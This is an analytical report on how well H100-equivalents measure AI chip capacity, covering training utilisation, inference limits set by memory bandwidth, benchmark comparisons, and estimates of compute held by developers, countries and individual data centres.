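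Measured matrix throughput helps rule out implausible readings. The second row requires 792 trillion operations per second, or 62% of the 1,280 trillion that Patel and colleagues measured for FP8 multiplication alone. That would take a very efficient program. The third row requires more than 1,280 trillion, so it can't describe a run of ordinary dense multiplications.

If a developer reveals only that it trained in FP8, 20% to 30% of the dense FP8 peak is a more reasonable starting assumption than 40%. For the same cluster, that range gives 1.0 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The lower end matches DeepSeek-V3, and the upper end matches a run like DeepL's if the BF16 version would have reached 40%. The range is based on only two cases, and a developer with better software could exceed it.

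If a utilisation figure covers only the time when the cluster was working normally, an analyst has to subtract failures and pauses from the calendar time before multiplying the two. Losing 10% of the 30 days would reduce the first estimate from 1.03 × 10²⁵ to 0.92 × 10²⁵.

Estimating training compute from a total in H100-equivalents can introduce another error. Ten thousand 8-bit H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium3 are about 7,860 chips, and their combined dense BF16 peak is 53% of that of 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in BF16, they would perform 0.55 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, compared with 1.0 × 10²⁵ for the H100s. Converting the total back into chips and using each chip's rate in the training format avoids this error.

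### Peak figures or measured benchmarks?

Peak figures are public for most chips and change only when a maker revises a specification, whereas measured performance can change within weeks. According to SemiAnalysis, new releases of AI software sometimes appear only days apart, so the results of a single test quickly become outdated. The cloud company Lambda reports that better configuration raised utilisation by a median of about 35% across ten training workloads on B200 and GB300 systems, without changing the models or data. If H100-equivalents were based on measured speed, a similar improvement could raise a company's total by about a third even if it bought no new chips.

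Utilisation also varies between runs on the same hardware, so no single discount would suit every owner of a given chip. In 2023, Epoch AI put the usual range in training at 20% to 70%, depending on factors such as the model's size and how developers divide it among chips.

The best argument for measured benchmarks is that they capture losses a specification omits. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, times how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. If a number format makes each step faster but slows learning, the measured time reflects both effects. The result also doesn't need to be divided by the chip's peak performance. Patel and colleagues consider the benchmark a good proxy for real training speed, but point out that it is hard to run and that companies tune their entries more heavily than an ordinary user would.

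MLPerf Training covers chip makers unevenly. By December 2024, NVIDIA had submitted a run with more than 11,000 H100s, while AMD had not submitted any training results. AMD has since joined, and its first multi-server entry came in the 2026 round, MLPerf Training 6.0. Because makers choose what to submit, analysts can't assume that the missing chips would have performed as well as those submitted.

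Even results for the same task may combine several changes. AMD reports that fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights ran 3.5 times as fast on the MI355X as in its earlier entry with the MI300X, although the newer chip's dense 8-bit peak is only 1.9 times as high. Between the two entries, AMD also improved its software and switched from an 8-bit to a 4-bit format, which it says roughly doubles the available arithmetic. The MI355X's 4-bit peak is 3.9 times the MI300X's 8-bit peak, so the measured gain is close to the increase in peak for the formats used.

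A benchmark result also depends on how well the model suits the chip. Google Cloud warns that gpt-oss-120B would make TPUs look slow because of its narrow attention dimension, and recommends comparing chips by tokens processed per second on models typical of the intended work. But owners can change their models as well as their software. Meta made training on the MI350X 20% faster by adapting its recommendation models to the chip's larger memory. A test with a fixed model would not have shown this gain.

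## How well does the unit predict inference capacity?

The 8-bit peak is a good guide to how fast a chip can process prompts, but a poor one to how many long conversations it can serve at once. Prompt processing (prefill) keeps the matrix units busy, while generating the answer (decoding) often depends more on memory capacity and bandwidth, which H100-equivalents don't measure. The mismatch between the unit and actual capacity is largest for AI agents, which carry out long tasks and repeatedly refer back to earlier text. NVIDIA's GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that it can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100.

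### Operations per byte

For each token, a chip does two operations with each of the model's weights. During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together. With a 4,096-token prompt in FP8, it reads each one-byte weight from memory and does 8,192 operations with it. Decoding is slower because each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to compute them one at a time. For a single user, it does only two operations with each byte it reads.

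Each second, an H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory, or about 590 operations per byte. A workload needs at least that ratio to keep the matrix units fully busy. Processing the prompt takes 8,192 operations per byte, so arithmetic limits the speed. Generating the single user's answer takes only two operations per byte, so the chip reaches at most 2 ÷ 590, or 0.3%, of its peak.

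jianyuh (2026), in *token economics*, summarises the rule from a lecture by the chip executive Reiner Pope: a decoding step takes at least as long as the slower of its two parts, the arithmetic and the memory reads. For a model with 70 billion weights in FP8, the arithmetic takes an H100 0.07 milliseconds per token and reading the weights takes 20.9. The user gets at most 48 tokens per second. Only more memory bandwidth would raise that limit.

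### Serving many users at once

Companies rarely run a large chip for one user at a time. Their software groups requests into a batch, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. With 100 users in a batch, the chip performs 200 operations for each byte it reads, instead of two. An H100 reaches its 8-bit peak at about 295 users.

The table applies this to the same 70-billion-weight model on three chips. The H200 has the same 8-bit peak as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth. The H20 has 15% of the H100's peak and 19% more bandwidth.

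| Users in the batch | Share of H100's peak used | H200's speed relative to H100 | H20's speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 11% | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| 128 | 43% | 1.43 | 0.35 |
| 295 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the relative speeds equal the chips' H100-equivalents. In the top two rows, they equal the ratios of memory bandwidth.

The calculation counts only the weights, but real servers must also store and read a key-value (KV) cache. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data read per user. An H100 that holds 70 gigabytes of weights has only 10 gigabytes left for caches, which may be too little for a batch of 295.

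Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) includes the cache in a model of a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. For the whole batch, the time divides as follows:

- **Arithmetic:** 1 millisecond per user for the prompt and 0.5 for the answer.
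- **Memory:** about 869 milliseconds to read the weights, however many users there are, plus 0.5 milliseconds per user to read the caches.

The rack can do arithmetic and read memory at the same time, because its software processes new prompts while it reads memory for other users' answers. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the memory reads take 919, so the matrix units are idle most of the time. With more than about 870 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the memory reads, and a larger batch no longer raises total output. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 0.3 milliseconds per user for the answer's arithmetic, which would raise that threshold to about 1,090 users.

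Longer prompts make arithmetic more important if the chip has to process them from scratch, because the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 25,000 tokens, the crossover falls to 130 users. An agent, however, resends almost the same text at every step, with a little added at the end. If the server has kept the cache, it can skip nearly all of the prefill, but it still has to store the cache and read it for every new token.

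Another technique, speculative decoding, makes more use of idle matrix units. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, doing more operations for each weight it reads. Epoch AI estimates that this increases total output 1.6 to 2 times.

Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of the earlier Kimi K2.5 to see how far real systems fall short of their specifications. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic rate but only 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure also includes the effect of time that GPUs spend exchanging data. According to its specifications, a GB200 can do 625 operations at 8-bit precision for each byte it moves from memory, but at these efficiencies the ratio rises to about 1,350. Memory and communication therefore limit more workloads than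 the specifications suggest.

Differences between workloads also make it hard to convert a total in H100-equivalents into a number of tokens. Epoch AI estimated that all GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

### Chips that the unit misjudges

The H200 is the clearest test because it has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100 but larger, faster memory. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article on the website of the investment firm Wing VC, the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Bandwidth alone would explain a factor of 1.43, and memory capacity probably accounts for the rest. With 70 gigabytes of weights loaded, an H200 has 71 gigabytes left for caches, seven times as much as an H100,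 so it can serve larger batches.

The H200's advantage over the H100 can also be small. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites AWS guidance that rates the H100 at about 3.5 times the throughput of a small GPU, the L4, and the H200 at about 3.8 times, which makes the H200 only about 9% faster than the H100. Counting the H200 as one H100-equivalent is therefore nearly right for some work but misses almost half of the chip's capacity for other work.

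The unit can understate the H20's inference capacity by a factor of eight. The H20 is rated at 0.15 H100-equivalents, but in the 70-billion-weight example it generates text faster than an H100 for batches of up to 44 users. The rating is accurate for prefill, where the H20 takes almost seven times as long as an H100.

Groq's LP30 shows the opposite weakness. It keeps its data in SRAM, fast memory built into the processor, instead of in separate memory chips. A rack of 256 LP30s has a dense FP8 peak of 315 petaFLOP/s, or 159 H100-equivalents, but only 128 gigabytes of memory, while 159 H100s have 12,720 gigabytes. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes in a 4-bit format. Eighteen H100s can hold them, but holding them on LP30s would take 11 racks, rated at 1,750 H100-equivalents.

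In exchange, the LP30 offers speed for a small number of users. Each chip can read its memory at about 150 trillion bytes per second, so at its peak it does only about eight operations per byte read. Generating an answer for a single user could in theory use a quarter of the chip's peak compute, compared with 0.3% on an H100. At very high speeds per user, GPUs are also held back by the delay before data starts to arrive from memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, this delay has not improved, while GPU memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold per generation.

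Software can recover part of this. SemiAnalysis reports that TileRT, a program that combines all the steps of decoding into one continuous job, ran a model with 744 billion weights on a server of B200s at up to 500 tokens per second for each user. That was about three times as fast as a GB300 rack running ordinary software, although the GB300 has a higher peak than the B200.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT is a harder case, because neither its arithmetic nor its bandwidth predicts the results. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports DeepSeek's measurements with its V4.1 Flash model:

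| | Ascend 950DT as a share of GB200 |
|---|---|
| Dense FP8 peak | 21% |
| Memory bandwidth | 50% |
| Prefill, tokens per second | 33% |
| Decoding, tokens per second | about 30% |

The article gives the share of FP8 peak as 17%, but its own figure of 1,034 trillion FLOP/s is 21% of the GB200's 5,000 trillion. The chip performs better in both phases than one would expect from its 0.52 H100-equivalents. Each card generated 2,469 tokens per second before DeepSeek improved its software and spread the model over 64 cards instead of 32, and now generates about 6,800. At the old speed, a card would have reached only about 11% of a GB200's output, and its 8-bit peak would have overstated its performance.

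### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

The Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, relative to one GB300. Its inputs are a chip's arithmetic rate, its support for short number formats, its memory capacity and bandwidth, and the speed of its links to other chips. Epoch AI calculates the index from a model of the hardware, so the index can cover chips that nobody has benchmarked.

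The result depends heavily on the workload, which the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request has 262,000 cached tokens of context and about 1,000 new tokens. The chip therefore computes prefill for less than 0.4% of the tokens but must store the cache for all of them.

Kimi K2.6 illustrates how much memory inference takes, although Epoch AI's index does not necessarily assume that model. The model's cache takes up about 35,000 bytes per token, or 9.2 gigabytes for 262,000 tokens. Its weights take up 500 gigabytes, and every group of closely linked GPUs needs its own copy of them.

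| Group of GPUs | Total memory (GB) | Left for caches (GB) | Requests that fit | Requests per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 | 140 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 | 628 | 68 | 8.5 |
| 72 GB300s | 20,700 | 20,200 | about 2,200 | 31 |

Based on memory capacity alone, a GB300 can hold 16 times as many requests as an H100 and 3.6 times as many as an H200. On the full index, its advantage is about 25 times over the H100 and eight times over the H200. An H200 is therefore worth roughly three H100s on the index, though it counts as only one H100-equivalent when measured by 8-bit compute.

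The index also gives different scores to systems that use the same silicon. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GPU in a GB300 rack scores about 1.9 times as high as one on an eight-GPU B300 board. One reason is that 72 linked GPUs can share a single copy of the weights. Splitting Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights across eight B300s would leave 93 of the 268 usable gigabytes free on each GPU, compared with 249 if they were split across 72 GPUs with the same memory.

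H100-equivalents overstate the gain in agent capacity from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation. A Rubin GPU has 3.5 times the dense 8-bit peak of a GB300 (Blackwell Ultra), but Epoch AI expects it to have only about 2.2 times the agent capacity. The earlier gain, from the H200 to Blackwell Ultra, is understated.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), Epoch AI applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the chips' combined inference capacity for agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while their 8-bit peak grew by a factor of 2.6. Inference capacity per unit of 8-bit peak therefore rose 77%.

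Most of the change came from Blackwell. By mid-2026, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips made up 50% of the total 8-bit peak and about 73% of the inference capacity. For the same 8-bit peak, they averaged 2.7 times the inference capacity of the other chips. Blackwell Ultra alone provided 47% of the inference capacity, and Google's TPU v7 provided about 14%. Growth may already be slowing, since the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier.

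Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in capacity. The interval reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies bought, but not the choice of workload, which probably matters more. In its May analysis, Epoch AI assumed that chips had to process each prompt from scratch. Under that assumption, it found that inference capacity was growing 3.4 times a year for both short and long prompts, the same rate it gave for arithmetic, so peak FLOP/s was a good measure of growth.

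The cached workload is closer to how agents now work. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a dataset of agentic coding sessions in which servers could reuse more than 95% of the cached context. They say such workloads now dominate inference traffic. A server that mostly handles short, unrelated questions would gain much less from a GB300 than the index implies.

Epoch AI also checked the index against measurements with Kimi K3. A GB300 delivered about half of its predicted throughput, which is unsurprising because the prediction ignores how mature a chip's software is. A GB300 would still be worth eight H200s if H200s also reached half of their predicted throughput, or four if they reached all of it.

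### What measured benchmarks show

Three organisations now test hardware on workloads that resemble real use, and each reports its results differently. SemiAnalysis runs AgentX on more than 1,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips and compares them by tokens per second per GPU and by cost per million tokens. According to its *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, SemiAnalysis compares every system at the same speed per user, such as 50 tokens per second, so that a chip can't rank first with answers too slow to be useful.

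Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs AgentPerf, which measures the largest number of users a system can serve at a set speed, with a limit on the wait for the first token. MLCommons, the industry group behind MLPerf, published the first results of MLPerf Endpoints on November 23, 2026. The results show the output of a whole system at many loads.

A system's inference output depends heavily on load. In NVIDIA's MLPerf Endpoints results for Vera Rubin, as Nexithon Technologies reports them, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second when handling 1,536 requests at once, but each user got only 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second and the total was 804. Total output differed by a factor of 61 on hardware with the same number of H100-equivalents.

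Set against these measurements, the 8-bit peak does very well in one test and badly in the others:

| Test | Chips compared | Ratio by 8-bit peak | Measured ratio per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 family, 8,000-token prompts | B300 and H200 | 2.3 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Kimi K3, AgentX | B300 and H200 | 2.3 | 30–85 |
| Kimi K3, AgentX | GB300 and B200 | 1.1 | 4.7–6.0 |
| AgentPerf | GB300 and H200 | 2.5 | 41 |

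The first row comes from SemiAnalysis' older type of test, with fixed prompts and 1,000-token answers. The close match may be partly luck, since the B300 has only 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth and also faster 4-bit arithmetic. Still, it supports using the 8-bit peak to predict capacity for ordinary chatbot requests to a model that fits comfortably on both systems.

Eight H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes, less than Kimi K3's 4-bit weights alone, so the model has to run across several servers, with slower links between them than within them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* lists 70 tokens per second per H200 at every speed per user, which suggests a single measurement. The true ratio is therefore uncertain, though probably far above 2.3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* confirms that chips of the H100's generation perform poorly on this test.

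The GB300's lead over the B200 is also uncertain, because SemiAnalysis publishes inconsistent figures for the GB300. Its comparison of the two chips lists 19,064 tokens per second per GB300 at 72 tokens per second per user, but its ranking of the fastest GPUs lists 8,047 at the easier target of 50. SemiAnalysis repeats its tests continuously as software changes, so the two figures probably come from different runs. Using the lower figure, the GB300 would be at most twice as fast as the B200.

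The results also depend on whether performance is measured per chip, per megawatt or per dollar. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 serves 57.5 agents and an H200 serves 1.4, a ratio of 41. Per megawatt, the ratio is 24. In the test with 8,000-token prompts, the B300 generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens as the H200, but each token is only 26% cheaper because the B300 costs more to rent. AMD's MI355X, which has the same H100-equivalents as a GB300, delivers more performance per dollar than the GB300 when users accept a total wait of 40 to 60 seconds.

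Benchmarks measure the whole system, including parts other than the chip. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran eight B300s for eight hours on recorded coding sessions. According to Nexithon Technologies, adding shared storage for old caches raised output by a factor of 3.7. Without it, 60% of the prefill work was spent on text that the system had already processed. WEKA has an interest in that result, but the explanation is plausible because GPU memory soon fills up when 512 sessions run at once.

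### Are operations on different architectures comparable?

*The Case for Fine Grained Tracking of Compute for AI* raises the broader objection that an operation is becoming a different unit of work on different kinds of chip, so adding up the chips' FLOP/s combines unlike quantities. One of its examples is FuriosaAI's RNGD, which is built around tensor contractions, an extension of matrix multiplication to tables with more than two dimensions. Another is Etched's Sohu, whose circuits are hardwired to run the operations of one type of neural network, the transformer.

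The argument is weaker for the number of operations than for the rate at which chips can do them. A 4,096-wide matrix multiplication takes 137 billion operations on any chip, however its circuits arrange them. The article says that a tensor contraction does more computation per unit of data, but this affects how often the chip has to fetch data, and so how much of its peak rate it can use. A maker could also count operations in an unusual way, but an analyst could detect this by dividing the operations a known model requires by the time the chip takes to run it.

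The objection does hold for the relation between peak and output. An H100 needs 590 operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak and an LP30 needs eight, so chips with the same FLOP/s figure can be very different. Replacing FLOP/s with memory bandwidth wouldn't solve the problem, because analysts usually track the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside a GPU's processor. An LP30 has no HBM, so it would count as zero.

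Inference capacity also depends on how owners combine their chips. NVIDIA's Rubin CPX platform assigns prefill (reading the prompt) to one group of GPUs and decoding (generating the text) to another, so each group can suit its task. An H20 is far more useful when it only decodes and faster chips handle prefill than when it has to do both. The article therefore proposes a separate model for each type of architecture, to track how it is designed, manufactured and used by its owners.

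The case for keeping a simple unit is mainly practical, since it gives a total for a fleet that contains several kinds of chip. Separate models for each architecture would describe each chip more accurately but would not provide that total. Dean, whose forecast uses Total Processing Performance, considers processing performance most relevant to training but "a strong proxy for inference compute too". The results support that view for 8,000-token prompts but contradict it for long agent sessions.

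Epoch AI's index keeps a common unit but ties it to one workload, which makes it more accurate for agents but also more likely to become outdated. Quilici and colleagues point out that agent workloads are changing fast, and a revised workload could change every chip's score, including those of chips sold years ago. The 8-bit peak wouldn't change, because it doesn't depend on a workload.

Unusual architectures may not yet distort the totals much. According to the article, GPU-based designs will probably remain dominant until about 2028, and extrapolating from them may not cause large errors before then. Evidence from AgentX and Epoch AI's index suggests that the larger error today comes from differences between GPUs, such as an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and a GB300 that shares 20,700 gigabytes with 71 others.

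## What do H100-equivalent totals show about companies and countries?

Most of the widely quoted totals in H100-equivalents come from Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of over 15 million, but the NVIDIA and Google data behind that figure stopped around October 2025.

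Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An older estimate of 3.3 a year covered the period since 2022, including 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. The newer figure doesn't include Rubin because NVIDIA had reported no Rubin sales by July 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as in the previous quarter. This total grew faster than the number of chips, which rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, because Google moved to more powerful chips.

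Estimates for individual AI developers are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the capacity that five of them used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
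| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. Anthropic's interval also overlaps OpenAI's, but Epoch AI considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind". Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, which supports that view. The ranking may have changed since then. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

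The United States has received 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI based these shares on customs records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted known supercomputers and found about 75% in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese sites as a lower bound because little information about those sites is public.

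### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Chipmakers seldom publish how many chips they sell, so for most of them Epoch AI works backwards from revenue:

H100-equivalents = revenue from a chip ÷ average price × H100-equivalents per chip

For NVIDIA, Epoch AI starts with the revenue the company reports for data-centre computing. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models, mostly using what NVIDIA tells investors about its product mix. It takes chip prices from press reports and analysts.

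For the B300, for example, most of the uncertainty in the H100-equivalent total could come from the chip's price. Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 imply sales of $23.3 billion at $43,000 per chip, or 541,000 chips, which equals 1.37 million H100-equivalents. With the same revenue, the total would be 1.55 million at a price of $38,000 and 1.20 million at $49,000. The published 90% interval, 1.16 to 1.61 million, is only slightly wider than that range.

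TPU totals take more steps to estimate because Google buys the chips through Broadcom. In 2025, Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips. Roughly 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of those sales, or $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%, so the same revenue implies 43% more chips at the lower margin. For the TPU v7 in the third quarter of 2025, the interval runs from 56,000 to 183,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of 3.3, compared with about two for most of Epoch AI's intervals.

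NVIDIA's disclosures provide a check on these estimates. Its figures through October 2025, 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China, come to 11.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, or 10.7 million H100-equivalents. The model's total is only 7% too low, partly because its overestimate of the older GPUs offsets some of its underestimate of Blackwells.

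Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon was well above the company's own figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips and said it was relatively confident that the number was above 2 million. A month later, Amazon put the number at 1.4 million. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure, which lowered its estimate from 1.64 million H100-equivalents to 0.92 million. The original estimate relied on satellite images and guesses about how much of the fleet was at two known sites, and a statistical interval can't protect against a wrong guess of that kind.

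Epoch AI also leaves out some chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, Intel's Gaudi and chips from several start-ups. It believes the omitted chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Estimates for China

China is harder to measure because some of its chips arrive illegally and some of its companies rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. If smuggling were the only uncertainty, the total would be between 1.6 and 2.9 million.

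| Estimate | What it includes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, through 2025 (implied) | chips in China, including smuggled ones | about 2 million |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | the same, plus access to Western clouds | about 2.7 million |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | capacity needed for China's AI workloads | about 2.8 million |
| IFP, for 2026 | chips in China plus foreign clouds | 4.6 million |

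ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same 8-bit definition as Epoch AI. The close agreement between its two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demand estimate depends heavily on one assumption. That estimate divides the chips needed for training and inference, about 558,000 H100-equivalents, by the share of China's chips in use at a given moment. ChinaTalk assumes a share of 20%, within a plausible range of 10% to 30%. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

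IFP's figure is higher partly because it is for a later year. The figure includes about 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. A total based on location would count those chips towards other countries.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026, Epoch AI compared a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the 1.112 million that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives for the Memphis site.

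The count for Colossus 2 comes mainly from SpaceX's IPO filing, which lists 110,000 GB200 processors, 110,000 GB300s and a planned expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Satellite images and estimates of cooling and power supply suggest the expansion was running by June 2026. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, the 440,000 GPUs come to 1.112 million.

Huawei published no such list. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI estimated the number of chips instead:

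1. It counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images. Four buildings could remove the heat from 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them were running.
2. It assumed that about 76% of the rack space was in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district. That left 170 megawatts for the three buildings.
3. It used Huawei's chip sales, with a delay for installation, to estimate which chips were inside. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs.
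4. It converted the chips at their 8-bit peak. Xataka gives the 910C as 76% of an H100, so the 910Cs provide nearly all of the 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators are consistent with this estimate, but they don't show which chips it contains. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With an error of up to that size, Horinger's total could be anywhere from 5% to 10% of Colossus 2's. The 910C's 8-bit rate is also an assumption. If the chip were no faster in INT8 than in 16-bit formats, the ratio would fall below 4%.

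The 7% ratio also holds for training in BF16, because the assumed 16-bit rates are half the 8-bit rates at both sites. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation in BF16, Colossus 2 would need 13 days for a run of that size and Horinger about 180. If FP8 made training 50% faster, as it did for DeepL, Colossus 2 would need nine days. Horinger would probably gain little from 8-bit training, since the 910C's assumed 8-bit rate is for INT8. These times assume that all the chips at each site can work on one run and that both sites reach the same utilisation. The assumption of equal utilisation favours Horinger, because Huawei's software is less mature.

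The ratio is less reliable for serving models. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports measured performance below the 76% implied by the chip's specifications. The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is probably much wider for long agent sessions, because a GB300 can do about 25 times the work of an H100. If a 910C could serve as many agents as an H100, Horinger would have little more than 1% of Colossus 2's capacity. This estimate is rough, because the H100's small memory limits it on this workload and the 910C might do better.

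Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI put it at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, or 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity. Neither Chinese site is a good guide to the national totals. China has 10% of world capacity, about 14% as much as the United States, which is twice the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2.

### Is the count or the unit the larger source of error?

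Epoch AI considers its conversions to H100-equivalents most accurate for training. For claims about training in 8 or 16 bits, uncertainty about the number of chips is therefore usually a larger problem than the conversion. The conversion matters more when the work uses 4-bit arithmetic or depends on memory.

| Claim | Uncertainty in the count | Effect of changing the unit | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|---|
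| OpenAI had more capacity than Google DeepMind | the intervals overlap | little between 8 and 16 bits | count |
| China had about 2 million H100-equivalents | 1.6–2.9 million from smuggling alone | little between 8 and 16 bits | count |
| Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents | small, because SpaceX listed its chips | 2.75 times the operations per second at 4 bits | unit |
| World capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year | errors partly cancel | 4.6-fold for agents | unit |
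| The US has many times China's capacity | a factor of about 1.8 from smuggling | a factor of 2.3 between FP8 and FP4 | similar |

Counting errors matter less for growth rates than for totals. If an analyst overestimates the number of chips by 20% every year, the growth rate stays the same. But the mix of chips changes each year, so a unit that undervalues the newest chips will understate growth.

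Errors in converting chips to H100-equivalents can be larger than the uncertainty in the chip counts. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the B200 "roughly 10 petaFLOPs of dense FP8 performance", but that is approximately its sparse rate. Using that figure would greatly exaggerate the American lead.

### What a single total combines

A total based on sales includes chips that have not been installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it said weeks. But chipmakers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, which lengthens the delay between sale and use.

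A company's total also depends on whether it counts the chips the company owns or the chips it uses. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but its lab, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million. Cloud customers and Google's other services used much of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. For example, Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI. Adding the chips SpaceXAI owns to the chips Anthropic uses would count that site twice.

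Which companies seem to dominate depends on whether capacity is counted by who owns it or who uses it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The five developers in the earlier table used a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the capacity in operation if 16 million were running, or 51% if only 12 million were. These totals leave out some capacity that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including it might raise each developer's figure by about 25%.

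Retired chips matter much less. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, but the chips it counts for 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even if owners had scrapped all of those chips, the total at the end of 2025 would be 8% lower. Retirements will matter more if sales slow, because old chips will then make up a larger share of the total.

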